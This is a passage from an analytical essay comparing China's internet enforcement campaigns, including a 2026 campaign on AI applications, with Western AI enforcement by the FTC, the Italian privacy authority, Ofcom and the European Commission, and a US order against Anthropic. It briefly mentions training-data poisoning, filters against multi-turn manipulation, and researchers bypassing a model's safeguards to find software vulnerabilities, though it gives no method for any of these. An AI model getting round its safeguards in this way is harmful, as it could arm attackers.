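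Local scales can be crude. The Beijing police, who also enforce the Cybersecurity Law, wrote their benchmark for the old fines and divided penalties into three bands: a warning, a fine of 10,000–50,000 yuan, and a fine of 50,000–100,000 yuan. The middle band covers both a company that ignored a correction order but has not yet caused harm and one whose system collapsed with heavy economic losses. In July 2026, Shanghai's industry and information technology commission allowed a more precise method, which assigns points for factors such as how long the violation lasted and whether the company corrected it. A company could use such a points table to estimate its likely fine in advance.

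A scale of penalties cannot make up for a vaguely defined offense. In September 2025, seven weeks after the benchmarks took effect, the CAC announced that it had penalized the news app Toutiao for showing "harmful information" on its list of trending topics. Jiang (2025), in *China's cyberspace regulator penalizes Toutiao for presenting 'harmful information'*, quotes the regulator's complaint that this had "undermined the online ecosystem". Even if Toutiao's managers knew the whole scale, they might not know which topics to remove.

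### Higher fines and informal pressure

The amended Cybersecurity Law caps fines at 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million for a responsible individual, according to Mondaq's *Revisions to Cybersecurity Law Completed*. Experts told CCTV News (2026) that platforms would now see that breaking the rules costs far more than it brings in, which may be true for small companies. But Alibaba's sales in China in 2019 were about 456 billion yuan, so the maximum company fine was equal to less than 12 minutes of sales. Large platforms have more reason to worry about losing their licenses or apps, and their managers about personal fines.

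The amendment raised fines, but it also added Article 73, which applies the penalty law's rules on leniency to cybersecurity cases and so confirms the grounds for avoiding those fines. It is hard to predict whether companies will pay more in total. MLex's *China's Internet regulator proposes tiered penalties, opening door to more fines* suggested that the CAC's draft benchmarks might lead to more fines. This is plausible, because an official who can point to a published scale takes less risk in setting a fine.

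Most contacts between regulators and companies do not lead to a penalty, and the penalty benchmarks do not limit what officials can ask of a company in an interview. In 2025 the internet regulators in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, held 259 enforcement interviews but penalized only 15 companies, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*.

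Many companies surely prefer an interview to a fine. But higher fines strengthen the officials' position in the interview. If refusing a request could bring a fine of 500,000 yuan instead of 100,000, a company has more reason to agree, even if it doubts the law requires what the officials want.

Published decisions are rare too, so companies have few examples to learn from. Bird & Bird's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Proposed Data Security Enforcement Rules* counted just over 30 public penalty decisions that cited the Data Security Law of 2021. Only two came from the CAC, and nearly all the others came from local police.

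### The special action against abusive enforcement

While the CAC was writing its benchmarks, the central government was dealing with some local governments that were short of money and used inspections and fines to raise it. Police even traveled to other provinces to seize private companies' assets, a practice Chinese commentators call "deep-sea fishing".

In January 2025, the State Council's general office published an opinion restricting inspections of businesses. In March, Premier Li Qiang announced a special action, organized by the Ministry of Justice, against arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and seizures. The special action was itself an enforcement campaign, but it targeted officials in order to stop abusive enforcement.

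The choice fits van der Kamp's view of campaigns as a way to control local officials, since officials who profit from fines won't stop just because a statute requires them to. The center was also preparing a permanent law, the Private Economy Promotion Law, which took effect on May 20, 2025. It requires agencies to treat private companies like any others when punishing them, and to disrupt their business as little as possible. It also bans officials from abusing their enforcement powers in other regions for economic gain.

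Officials have described the results of the special action mainly as fewer inspections, corrected cases and money recovered for companies. The number of inspections is the least informative of these, because the same total can include very different numbers of abusive visits. In a hypothetical city, inspectors make 10,000 visits one year, 2,000 of them abusive, and 7,000 visits the next. If they cut abusive visits first, none remain and useful visits fall from 8,000 to 7,000. If they cut all visits evenly, 1,400 abusive visits remain and useful ones fall to 5,600.

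Recovered money is better evidence, because somebody had to identify a specific company and wrong. But it doesn't show how many companies never complained. A drive to reduce inspections can also weaken routine enforcement, the supposed alternative to campaigns. If inspectors stay away from factories and food sellers because each visit counts against them, violations may build up until the leadership orders another crackdown.

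### Supervising the enforcers

In December 2025 Li signed a State Council regulation on supervising administrative enforcement. It has 44 articles and took effect on February 1, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues regulations on supervision over administrative law enforcement* (2025). It gives the justice department of each government, from the county level up, the permanent task of supervising that government's enforcement agencies. The abuses it lists include the same arbitrary fees, fines, inspections and seizures that the campaign targeted, as well as enforcement for profit and unlawful enforcement in other regions. The departments also check whether agencies apply discretion benchmarks.

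If an agency fails to act, the justice department can send it a letter urging it to do its job. If the agency acts unlawfully or clearly improperly, the department can issue a written opinion telling it to correct the problem. If the agency ignores either document, the department can ask the government to issue a binding decision. The department can also publicly name the agency or recommend that an official lose the right to enforce the law.

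Many of the regulation's supervision methods come from campaigns. Supervisors can make undercover visits, order an agency to inspect itself, and summon its head to a regulatory interview. Provincial and national supervisors can also carry out "special supervision" of a chosen problem, based on decisions by the party leadership and the State Council, with a work plan and a schedule. The regulation therefore serves partly as a standing legal basis for further special actions against officials.

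The main limitation of this supervision is that it all takes place inside the government. A county justice bureau has to judge the work of other bureaus under the same county leaders, who may need the income from fines. Supervisors also have to check that agencies carry out the central leadership's major decisions on enforcement, so an agency could get into trouble for doing too little in a campaign as well as for abusing companies during it.

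It is unclear how much of this applies to the CAC. The regulation covers organizations that laws authorize to manage public affairs, which might include the CAC, but it is hard to imagine a justice department telling a party body under Xi Jinping to withdraw a penalty.

Some local governments have begun to adopt more detailed rules under the new regulation. Fujian province, for instance, adopted rules on the training, qualifications and management of enforcement staff, effective October 1, 2026.

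### Whether campaigns can build law

Researchers disagree about whether campaigns and legal reform help or undermine each other. Biddulph, Cooney and Zhu (2012), in *Rule of Law with Chinese Characteristics*, argue that campaigns can contribute to lawmaking. They studied a campaign that ran from 2004 to 2007 to get construction companies to pay their migrant workers. Biddulph later described the campaign in more detail.

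Withholding wages was already illegal, but labor inspectors were few and local governments often influenced them. In the early 2000s the media reported sympathetically on unpaid workers, including one who asked Premier Wen Jiabao for help. Protests spread, and the leadership began to worry about social order. A committee under a vice premier set targets for each agency. Provinces that missed their targets faced public criticism, and local officials risked losing bonuses and promotions.

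The committee also told agencies to find gaps in the rules and draft new rules to fill them. Local governments introduced rules on unpaid wages, and the campaign prompted national labor laws more favorable to workers. A campaign can lead to legal reform because it forces many agencies to look at the same problem at once and gives reformers temporary support from top leaders.

But the new laws didn't solve the problem. A senior leader declared the campaign a success in March 2008, yet the government has run another wages campaign every year before the Lunar New Year, when migrant workers go home. In 2016 the labor ministry still counted 2.369 million migrant workers with wage arrears. Biddulph argues that repeated campaigns also subordinate law to politics and take staff and money from the agencies that would need to provide steady enforcement.

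The University of Cologne's summary of Habicht's research on immigration is more positive, describing combining law and campaigns as an effective way to govern. Feng Jia's *Reflections on China's campaign-style environmental governance and the way forward* reviews a similar debate among Chinese scholars about pollution. Campaigns can make up for regular policies that fail, particularly where clean air conflicts with targets for economic growth.

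The opposing view is that China has rule by law, in which the government uses law as a tool but no court can bind the top leadership. On this view, better statutes may improve ordinary cases but cannot stop the next campaign. The party's statements support the premise about courts. Its 2014 decision on legal reform described party leadership and "socialist rule of law" as identical, and in 2017 the president of the Supreme People's Court warned against the idea of judicial independence.

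The wages campaign is also good evidence for this view. Its organizers told the courts to give priority to wage claims, waive fees, and find in favor of migrant workers where possible. The workers probably deserved to win most of these cases, but courts that take part in campaigns, even for good causes, can't easily restrain the harmful ones.

In *When Political Campaigns Decide Criminal Cases*, Chi Yin sums up the problem as "what one campaign gives, the next takes away". Yin describes how Xu Xin, a defense lawyer and frequent critic of party policies, was excited about a party campaign to clean up the police and the courts. If lawyers see a campaign as their best hope against official abuse, they evidently don't expect much from lawsuits. Businesses that welcomed the 2025 special action were in a similar position, since another campaign could reverse their gains.

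*Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era* (Brookings, 2019), also by Horsley, offers a way to combine the two views. It describes a dual system in which increasingly sophisticated laws protect most people most of the time, but the authorities act outside the law against anyone they consider a danger to the party-state.

### What appeals and lawsuits show

If legal reform can draw on campaigns, new rules should follow them, but the record is mixed. The State Council issued its supervision regulation nine months after the special action began, and the regulation covers the same abuses, although officials may already have been working on it. But in app privacy, after four campaigns and two drafts, regulators have not yet issued the general rules they proposed in 2021 and 2026.

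If the law can restrain campaigns, companies should sometimes win challenges against regulators. Chinese courts hear hundreds of thousands of lawsuits against government agencies every year. The government has also strengthened administrative reconsideration, in which it reviews its own agencies' decisions. A revised law took effect in January 2024, and new implementing rules followed on July 1, 2026. Fujian's finance department says these changes are meant to make reconsideration the main channel for disputes with the government.

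Hardly any of this seems to reach the CAC. Horsley reported in DigiChina in 2022 that few people had tried to sue the CAC's offices and that there was no known lawsuit against the central one. Horsley also found no information on whether anyone had ever applied for reconsideration of a CAC decision, a process the CAC would handle itself. The largest companies have not tested the system either. Alibaba waived its hearing, and Ant accepted its fine the same night.

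A lack of lawsuits is ambiguous, because a company may also accept a penalty that is correct or too small to contest. Neither reason convincingly explains Didi's case, since it had 8 billion yuan at stake and a serious argument that the CAC had applied the privacy law retroactively. An appeal would not normally have suspended the fine, and the CAC still controlled whether the app could return to the stores.

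The evidence partly supports each view. Campaigns can lead to new laws when the leadership wants them. Those laws can help a small company dispute a fine from a local office, but they have not given large platforms a realistic way to resist a campaign.

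## The 2026 campaign on AI applications

On April 30, 2026, the CAC launched a campaign on AI applications, planned to last four months, as part of the yearly "Clear and Bright" series. China already had standing rules for AI services. Much of the campaign enforced duties that companies have all year round, so it shows fairly clearly what a campaign adds to routine enforcement.

### The standing duties

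Rules in force since August 2023 cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in China, but not companies that only use it internally. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must either file its model or register its app. A company with its own model files it with the CAC through the local cyberspace office, and generally has to explain the model's origin, its training data and how the company controls its output. A company that builds an app on a model somebody else has filed only has to register the app with the local office. In both cases the app must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

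Companies easily misunderstand these procedures. *企业AI备案了吗？* (朱 and 吕, 2026) describes a company that connected its product to a filed model and assumed the model's filing also covered the product. The local cyberspace office disagreed during an inspection and told the company to correct this. The rules also don't specify how much a company can retrain a filed model before needing a separate filing.

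Providers must also filter out illegal content, and many must assess the safety of their service. Since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated material. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) explains that visible labels inform the audience, while hidden ones in a file's metadata help officials trace who is responsible.

The law firm Han Kun judged in a late April 2026 overview that China's system of AI rules had largely taken shape. The CAC launched its campaign at almost the same time, which is further evidence against Ren's theory that campaigns are a stopgap.

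### Two phases

The first phase focused mostly on companies. According to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), officials looked for weak safety review and filtering, missing labels, services without the required filing or registration, and "data poisoning" (planting misleading material in the data a model learns from). The CAC also opened a special page for public complaints.

The second phase mostly targeted what people did with AI, such as spreading false information, impersonating others or making content harmful to children. 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports the results.

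| | First phase, reported July 6 | Second phase, reported September 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI products, websites and apps dealt with | over 14,000 | over 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | over 6 million | over 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalized | over 26,000 | over 49,000 |
| AI goods taken off sale | over 1,300 | not given |
| Open-source datasets removed | 9 | not given |

Two of the September figures are lower than the July figures, so they can't be totals for the whole campaign, although Xinhua's English report presents them that way. If they cover only the second phase and nothing was counted twice, the campaign removed about 11.6 million items and acted against some 75,000 accounts and 16,400 products.

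The CAC does not seem to have published a closing report. In the September report, which came out just as the four months ended, the CAC still spoke of summing up the results. In late November the CAC's magazine reviewed a year of internet governance and mentioned the campaign, but gave no totals for it.

### What the counts leave out

It is unclear what happened to the 14,000 products. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), from a Chinese state news site, says the authorities removed them, but the Chinese original uses a vaguer word, *chuzhi* ("dealt with"), which could also cover products that were corrected and stayed online.

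The reports also don't give the number of companies responsible. By the end of April, companies had filed or registered 1,398 generative AI services and apps nationwide, so in about two months officials dealt with ten times as many products as had ever gone through the official procedures. That suggests many developers were ignoring the rules, though it may overstate how many, because the 14,000 products include AI agents, such as chatbot characters, and one platform can host thousands of those. They also include products that may have been properly filed but had some other fault, such as a missing label.

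An AI application with a missing label and a sexually explicit chatbot that children can use each count as one product. Someone who opens a new account after losing one may be counted twice, and nobody has reported how often that happened.

The number of removals also depends on how much AI content there is. Xinhua reports that people in China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of 100 million clips break the rules one year and 0.5% of 1.4 billion do the next. The number of clips that break the rules would rise from 1 million to 7 million, even though their share halved. A sevenfold increase in removals from one campaign to the next could therefore reflect progress, failure, or only growth in the amount of AI content.

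Neither report mentions how many fines officials imposed or how large they were. The September report lists warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure as measures against companies that refuse to make corrections. The CAC partly hid the names of the accounts it gave as examples and said only that they had been dealt with under the law and "agreements", which presumably means the platforms' terms of service. If a platform closes an account under its own terms, the user has no official penalty to appeal against.

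### Whether more companies registered

The CAC's regular announcements of new filings and registrations are better evidence of whether companies changed their behavior. Companies initiate these filings and registrations themselves, so the numbers don't depend on how hard inspectors looked in the way the tallies do.

| Period in 2026 | New models filed | New apps registered | Total filed | Total registered |
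|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to April 30 | | | 868 | 530 |
| May–June | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

The April totals are in 朱 and 吕's article. The later ones appear in 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

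Filings hardly changed, but registrations more than tripled between the first two months of the campaign and the two months after it ended. This is roughly what one would expect if the campaign worked, because the makers of large models mostly knew they had to file, whereas many app developers seem to have believed that someone else's filing was enough. Applications also take time, so a developer alarmed by the campaign in June might not appear in the figures until September.

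Other explanations are possible. The number of AI apps may be growing faster than the number of models, or local offices may have become quicker at processing applications. The table also has no two-month figure from before the campaign, so the 68 registrations in May and June could have been unusually few. And 955 registered apps is still few compared with the 14,000 products from the first phase.

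Even if the campaign did cause the increase, registration is an easy case for residual deterrence because it is a one-time step, like adding a privacy notice, and developers save little by undoing it.

### Local methods and company changes

Local offices used different methods in the first phase. Beijing combined self-inspection by platforms with regular patrols, technical screening and follow-up of complaints. Shanghai set separate requirements for each type of platform and, in the second phase, relied heavily on platforms auditing themselves. Guangdong brought several departments together and used on-site supervision and regulatory interviews.

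Beijing's patrols are the closest to routine enforcement because inspectors can continue them after a campaign ends. They can also find services whose owners don't intend to report them. Shanghai's approach needs fewer officials, but it depends on how willing platforms are to find problems in their audits. It also can't reach developers who run websites without a platform.

Zhejiang province may have had the most useful idea. Its office had companies run frequent regression tests, which repeat old tests after a system is changed to check that earlier faults have not come back. If regulators kept the results, they could see whether a model's filters still worked six months later. No province has published such results, and the CAC did not break down its totals by province, so it is impossible to say which method worked best.

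The CAC also named companies that had made changes:

- Huawei's app store began checking whether generative AI apps had the required filing and labels.
- Alibaba improved its matching of known illegal content and its blocking of keywords.
- Zhipu, a model developer, built a review system that checks text and images, including conversations in which a user's real intention emerges only after several messages.
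- MiniMax, another developer, worked on blocking people who try to write viruses or phishing software with its models.
- DeepSeek added checks for manipulated samples when it collects and prepares training data.

These descriptions come from the regulator and include no test results. The CAC didn't say how much Alibaba's filter had improved, or whether DeepSeek had planned its checks anyway. Developers have good commercial reasons to keep poisoned data out of their models even without a campaign.

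Huawei's change is probably the most important for routine enforcement. It turns a duty that officials must actively enforce into a condition for entering the app store, as MIIT did with privacy. According to the CAC, by September the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had stricter entry requirements and were retesting apps already on sale. Outsiders can check this fairly easily by looking for unregistered AI apps in the stores. But websites and the small programs that run inside WeChat don't pass through these stores, so somebody still has to search for them.

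### Penalties outside the campaign

Regulators had also enforced the same duties without a dedicated AI campaign. In November 2025, less than three months after the labeling rules took effect, they summoned the operators of a group of apps that lacked the required AI-content labels and set deadlines for corrections. They had some of the apps removed from stores or shut down, according to MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025).

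The best-known case came two days before the campaign began. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the CAC named three products of ByteDance, the company behind Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart: the video editor CapCut, the chatbot app Catbox and the image generator Dreamina. Local officials summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalized the responsible staff. The CAC cited the laws and rules involved but did not describe the faults in detail or mention a fine.

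On September 15, two weeks after the second-phase report, the CAC published ten recent enforcement cases, two of which concerned AI. A company in Sichuan province ran a small program inside WeChat that generated text and images without visible or hidden labels, and had not assessed the program's safety. Officials ordered the program offline. A company in Jiangsu province ran two websites that passed users' questions on to other companies' models, also without a safety assessment. Officials warned the company and ordered it to correct the problem.

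These two cases are more instructive than anything in the campaign reports because other developers can read what each company did, which rules it broke and what happened to it. But the CAC left out the companies' names, so readers cannot check whether they later complied.

Six of the ten cases ended in fines, but neither of the AI cases did. One reason may be that the 2023 rules on generative AI provide for warnings, correction orders and suspension, and leave fines to other laws. The CAC didn't publish the amounts of the six fines, which concerned matters such as hacked websites and leaked data, so companies can't use these cases to see how officials apply its new penalty benchmarks.

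Amounts can only be compared with those of another agency. In February 2026 SAMR published five cases of unfair competition involving AI as guidance for businesses, according to National Law Review's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Five Typical Cases* (2026). In one of them, a Shanghai company called Entropy Cloud had to pay 62,692.7 yuan for deceptive marketing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 62’692.7 fine* (2026). That case falls under competition law, not the AI rules.

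So regulators were more open about their reasons in routine enforcement of the AI rules than in the campaign, at least in the September cases, but no more open about money. Routine enforcement was also mostly mild. MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026) reports that in 2025 all of the CAC's local offices together summoned 5,811 websites and platforms, warned 1,646 and fined 521, or about eleven summonses for every fine. These figures cover every kind of internet violation. The AI campaign's main effect was to make officials look for many more violations at once. It probably didn't make penalties for developers much heavier.

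### Whether the campaigns now follow a cycle

The CAC's campaigns on algorithms have not come at regular intervals. The first began in April 2022, and the second, planned to last three months, began in November 2024. The second went ahead even though the leadership was trying to encourage platform companies. Zuo reports in *Support or regulate?* that within the same few days Premier Li Qiang promised them more support and the party's main newspaper published a friendly commentary. An economist at Fudan University told Zuo that officials were afraid strict regulation would "go to extremes" but couldn't ignore the problems.

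Zhang's model therefore seems to apply less to small campaigns, which the CAC can run without frightening investors very much.

There is no sign so far of a third national campaign on algorithms. Instead, in January 2026 the party commission above the CAC issued a trial list of prohibited algorithm practices for platforms that provide everyday services. According to the CAC's magazine, platforms then made 63 changes, including to how they assign orders, estimate times and set commissions. A published list is closer to routine regulation than the 2022 order to correct "unsatisfactory results" was.

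AI campaigns look more regular. China Daily (2025) describes a three-month campaign in spring 2025 that followed nearly the same plan as the 2026 one. Officials first went after illegal AI services and missing labels, and then after impersonation, rumors and pornography. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) calls the 2026 campaign the latest edition of an annual mechanism. Two campaigns are too few to establish a cycle, but a developer would be unwise to rule out another in spring 2027.

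Other campaigns ran during much of the rest of 2026. In January the broadcasting regulator ran a one-month drive against videos that use AI to distort classic films and television series. Jiang (2026) reports in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* that the CAC began a month-long Spring Festival campaign in February whose targets included AI misuse. Digital Policy Alert dates a batch of the CAC's labeling cases to the day that campaign began, so it is hard to say whether those cases were routine. By late July the authorities had also started a four-month campaign on AI content that harms children, according to the OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors* (2026), although the main AI campaign was addressing the same problem at the time.

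Together, these campaigns covered more than eight of the first eleven months of the year. Platforms now have hardly any time between campaigns when they could relax their controls on harmful content. But developers' duties were a main target only in the first phase of the AI campaign, which lasted about two months. Someone who runs an unregistered service or leaves off labels may still go long periods with few officials looking.

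This matters more for labels than for registration, because a developer can switch labels off after each campaign, as the coal plants did with their scrubbers. Regular spot checks would work better for labels than a yearly campaign at a known time of year.

The broadcasting regulator's drive shows one way to move from a campaign to routine enforcement. On February 1, as soon as the month-long drive ended, the regulator made the work permanent, and some of the main video platforms now publish monthly results. 李 (2026), in *持续整治“AI魔改” 10月清理违规视频1.1万余条*, reports that these platforms removed over 11,000 videos and acted against more than 30 accounts in October. Removal counts still have their usual problems, but a monthly series at least makes it possible to notice if platforms lose interest after the campaign.

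## Enforcement sweeps in the United States and Europe

Western regulators also pursue issues that have just been in the news, and they sometimes announce several cases on one theme together, usually called a sweep. In *The Campaign Enforcement Style*, Van Rooij compares Chinese campaigns with politically induced law enforcement in the West and concludes that campaigns are not uniquely Chinese. Four more recent episodes, all involving AI, offer a test of that conclusion.

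### Operation AI Comply

On September 25, 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Its chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Like most Chinese technology campaigns, the sweep enforced existing rules, mainly the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act.

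The FTC (2024) accused three of the five businesses of promising customers easy money from online shops that AI would help to run. According to the agency, Ascend Ecom's customers lost at least $25 million and FBA Machine's lost more than $15.9 million. Ecommerce Empire Builders charged up to $35,000 for a ready-made shop. AI was mostly a new sales pitch for an old kind of fraud. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that FTC staff called these cases "oldies but not-so-goodies".

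The FTC took all three to federal court. Judges temporarily halted the businesses and put them under receivers, outsiders who run a company while its case continues. American regulators can also stop a company before proving a violation, but in these cases they first had to persuade a judge.

The agency settled the other two cases through its own administrative procedure. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its chatbot was as good as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop claiming without evidence that the service could replace a professional. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews, and some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of them. Rytr agreed to stop offering this function. The public had 30 days to comment on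 both settlements before the commissioners decided whether to make them final.

Operation AI Comply looks more like fairly steady enforcement with a publicity push than like van Rooij's cycle of lax and harsh periods. The FTC had already filed the FBA Machine case in June. It also listed five earlier AI cases that the sweep built on, and set no end date for the sweep.

### The reversal on Rytr

The commissioners approved four of the cases unanimously but split three to two on Rytr. Andrew Ferguson, one of the dissenters, argued that the majority's reasoning would equally condemn makers of pencils, printers or other tools that somebody might use for a false advertisement. The majority made the order final on December 16, 2024, five weeks before Donald Trump returned to office.

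Ferguson then became chairman. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency canceled Rytr's order on December 22, its first action under that instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Broadband Breakfast reported that only two of the five commission seats were filled by then, both by Republicans.

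The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains the decision over six pages. The original case relied on two legal theories. Under one of them, a company breaks the law if it gives others the means to deceive. The commissioners listed three situations in which courts or the FTC had accepted this:

- the supplier provides the deceptive material itself
- the product is inherently deceptive
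- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that customers will use the product illegally

The commissioners found that Rytr fit none of these. Its tool could also write the first draft of an honest review, and the FTC had never alleged that anyone had published a false review. The other theory was unfairness, which requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The commissioners found that the FTC had not properly alleged any injury.

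The lack of a single published fake review is a weakness in the original case, and a judge might well have thrown it out. But Rytr settled, so no judge ever considered the case, just as no judge tested the decision against Alibaba. The FTC did not cite new facts or a new law when it changed its position. The main change was in who sat on the commission. Rytr's order lasted about a year, so companies that had used it as a guide to the law could not rely on it for long.

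The reversal was at least predictable, because anyone who read the two dissents in September 2024 could work out what would happen to the case if the dissenters gained a majority. Chinese companies rarely see disagreements among their regulators so openly. The change was also limited, since the FTC kept its order against DoNotPay and cited it as an example of the AI cases it would continue to bring.

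### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted OpenAI first and formally penalized it much later, as the CAC did with Didi. According to the judgment of Rome's civil court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had a data breach on March 20, 2023. Ten days later, the Garante used an urgent procedure to ban OpenAI temporarily from processing the personal data of people in Italy. On April 11, after OpenAI offered to cooperate, the Garante agreed to lift the ban if the company made several changes by April 30. It also ordered a campaign in the Italian media to explain how ChatGPT uses personal data.

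ChatGPT became available again in Italy on April 28, after about four weeks, compared with 18 months for the halt on Didi's new registrations. The formal case against OpenAI took far longer. The Garante notified OpenAI of its charges in January 2024, and the company replied in writing in March and at a hearing in April. On November 2 the Garante fined it 15 million euros and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not carried out the media campaign of 2023. The Garante announced the fine in December, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported.

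OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the whole amount. A year later the court annulled the Garante's decision because of a rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Under that rule, a company that operates across the EU normally answers to a single lead authority, in the country where it has its main establishment. Ireland's authority had formally recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on February 15, 2024, less than three weeks after OpenAI received the Italian charges.

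The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by that date, and said it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion by the EU's data protection board that a pending case moves to the new lead authority as long as nobody has made a final decision. The judge also saw a practical problem with the Garante's distinction, because a court would have to examine the violations in detail to determine which authority was allowed to examine them.

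OpenAI had raised ten objections, and the judge upheld this one without ruling on the other nine. So the Italian case ended, almost three years after the ban, without a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the judgment as overturning the substance of the decision, which isn't quite right. But it also points out that the decision was the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI that any European authority had adopted.

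The same month, a court in Luxembourg annulled a GDPR fine of 746 million euros against Amazon. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not considered whether the company was negligent. European courts do restrain regulators, but they can also let a company that broke the rules escape a fine because of the regulator's mistake.

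### The Grok investigations

In the last week of 2025, people were using Grok, the AI chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics examined images from that week, drawing on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, Computer Weekly reported. There were also reports of sexualized images of children.

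Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026, set a deadline of January 9, and opened a formal investigation on January 12, according to Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. Three days later, X said it had taken measures to stop Grok from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept the case open. X blocked such images only in places where they are illegal and limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Britain's privacy regulator opened its own investigation. On January 26, the European Commission announced a case under the EU's law on online platforms, in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

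Of the four episodes, this one looks most like a Chinese campaign. Regulators acted soon after a scandal, several of them moved in the same month, and the company changed its product before anyone had established a violation. (X was also facing a public outcry, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the regulators.)

But there is no sign that anyone ordered these authorities to act together, and they were investigating different questions. Ofcom was examining whether X had protected people in Britain from illegal content, while the European Commission was examining whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. EU law also limits duplication, because once the Commission opens such a case, national regulators in the EU lose their powers under the same law over the suspected violations, as IT-Online explains. In China, by contrast, a platform like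 Meituan can face several procedures at once.

Western regulators can open a case quickly but may take much longer to finish it. The Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and took two years to fine the company 120 million euros over part of it, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. Ofcom has to send a company a provisional decision before a final one. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue but needs a court order to block a website, according to Mediaweek's *UK launches investigation into Elon Musk's Grok AI*. The CAC, by contrast, had Didi's app removed from stores within days, without a court order.

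### The order against Anthropic

The US government's action against the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 does not fit the contrast with China that these cases suggest, in which Western regulators may be slow but explain themselves and answer to judges.

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced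 AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no detailed explanation of the security concern. It later emerged that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarizes both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other companies' models could also find. It later tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable, and reported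 that all could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government had not published any evidence for its version.

The legal basis was also shaky. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a license to export something. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China. They take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would normally need. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a provision on military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model, and the department had treated cloud computing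 as a service outside these controls.

The government approved Mythos for a group of American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had in the meantime trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often. It also says the company promised the government earlier access to important new models, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

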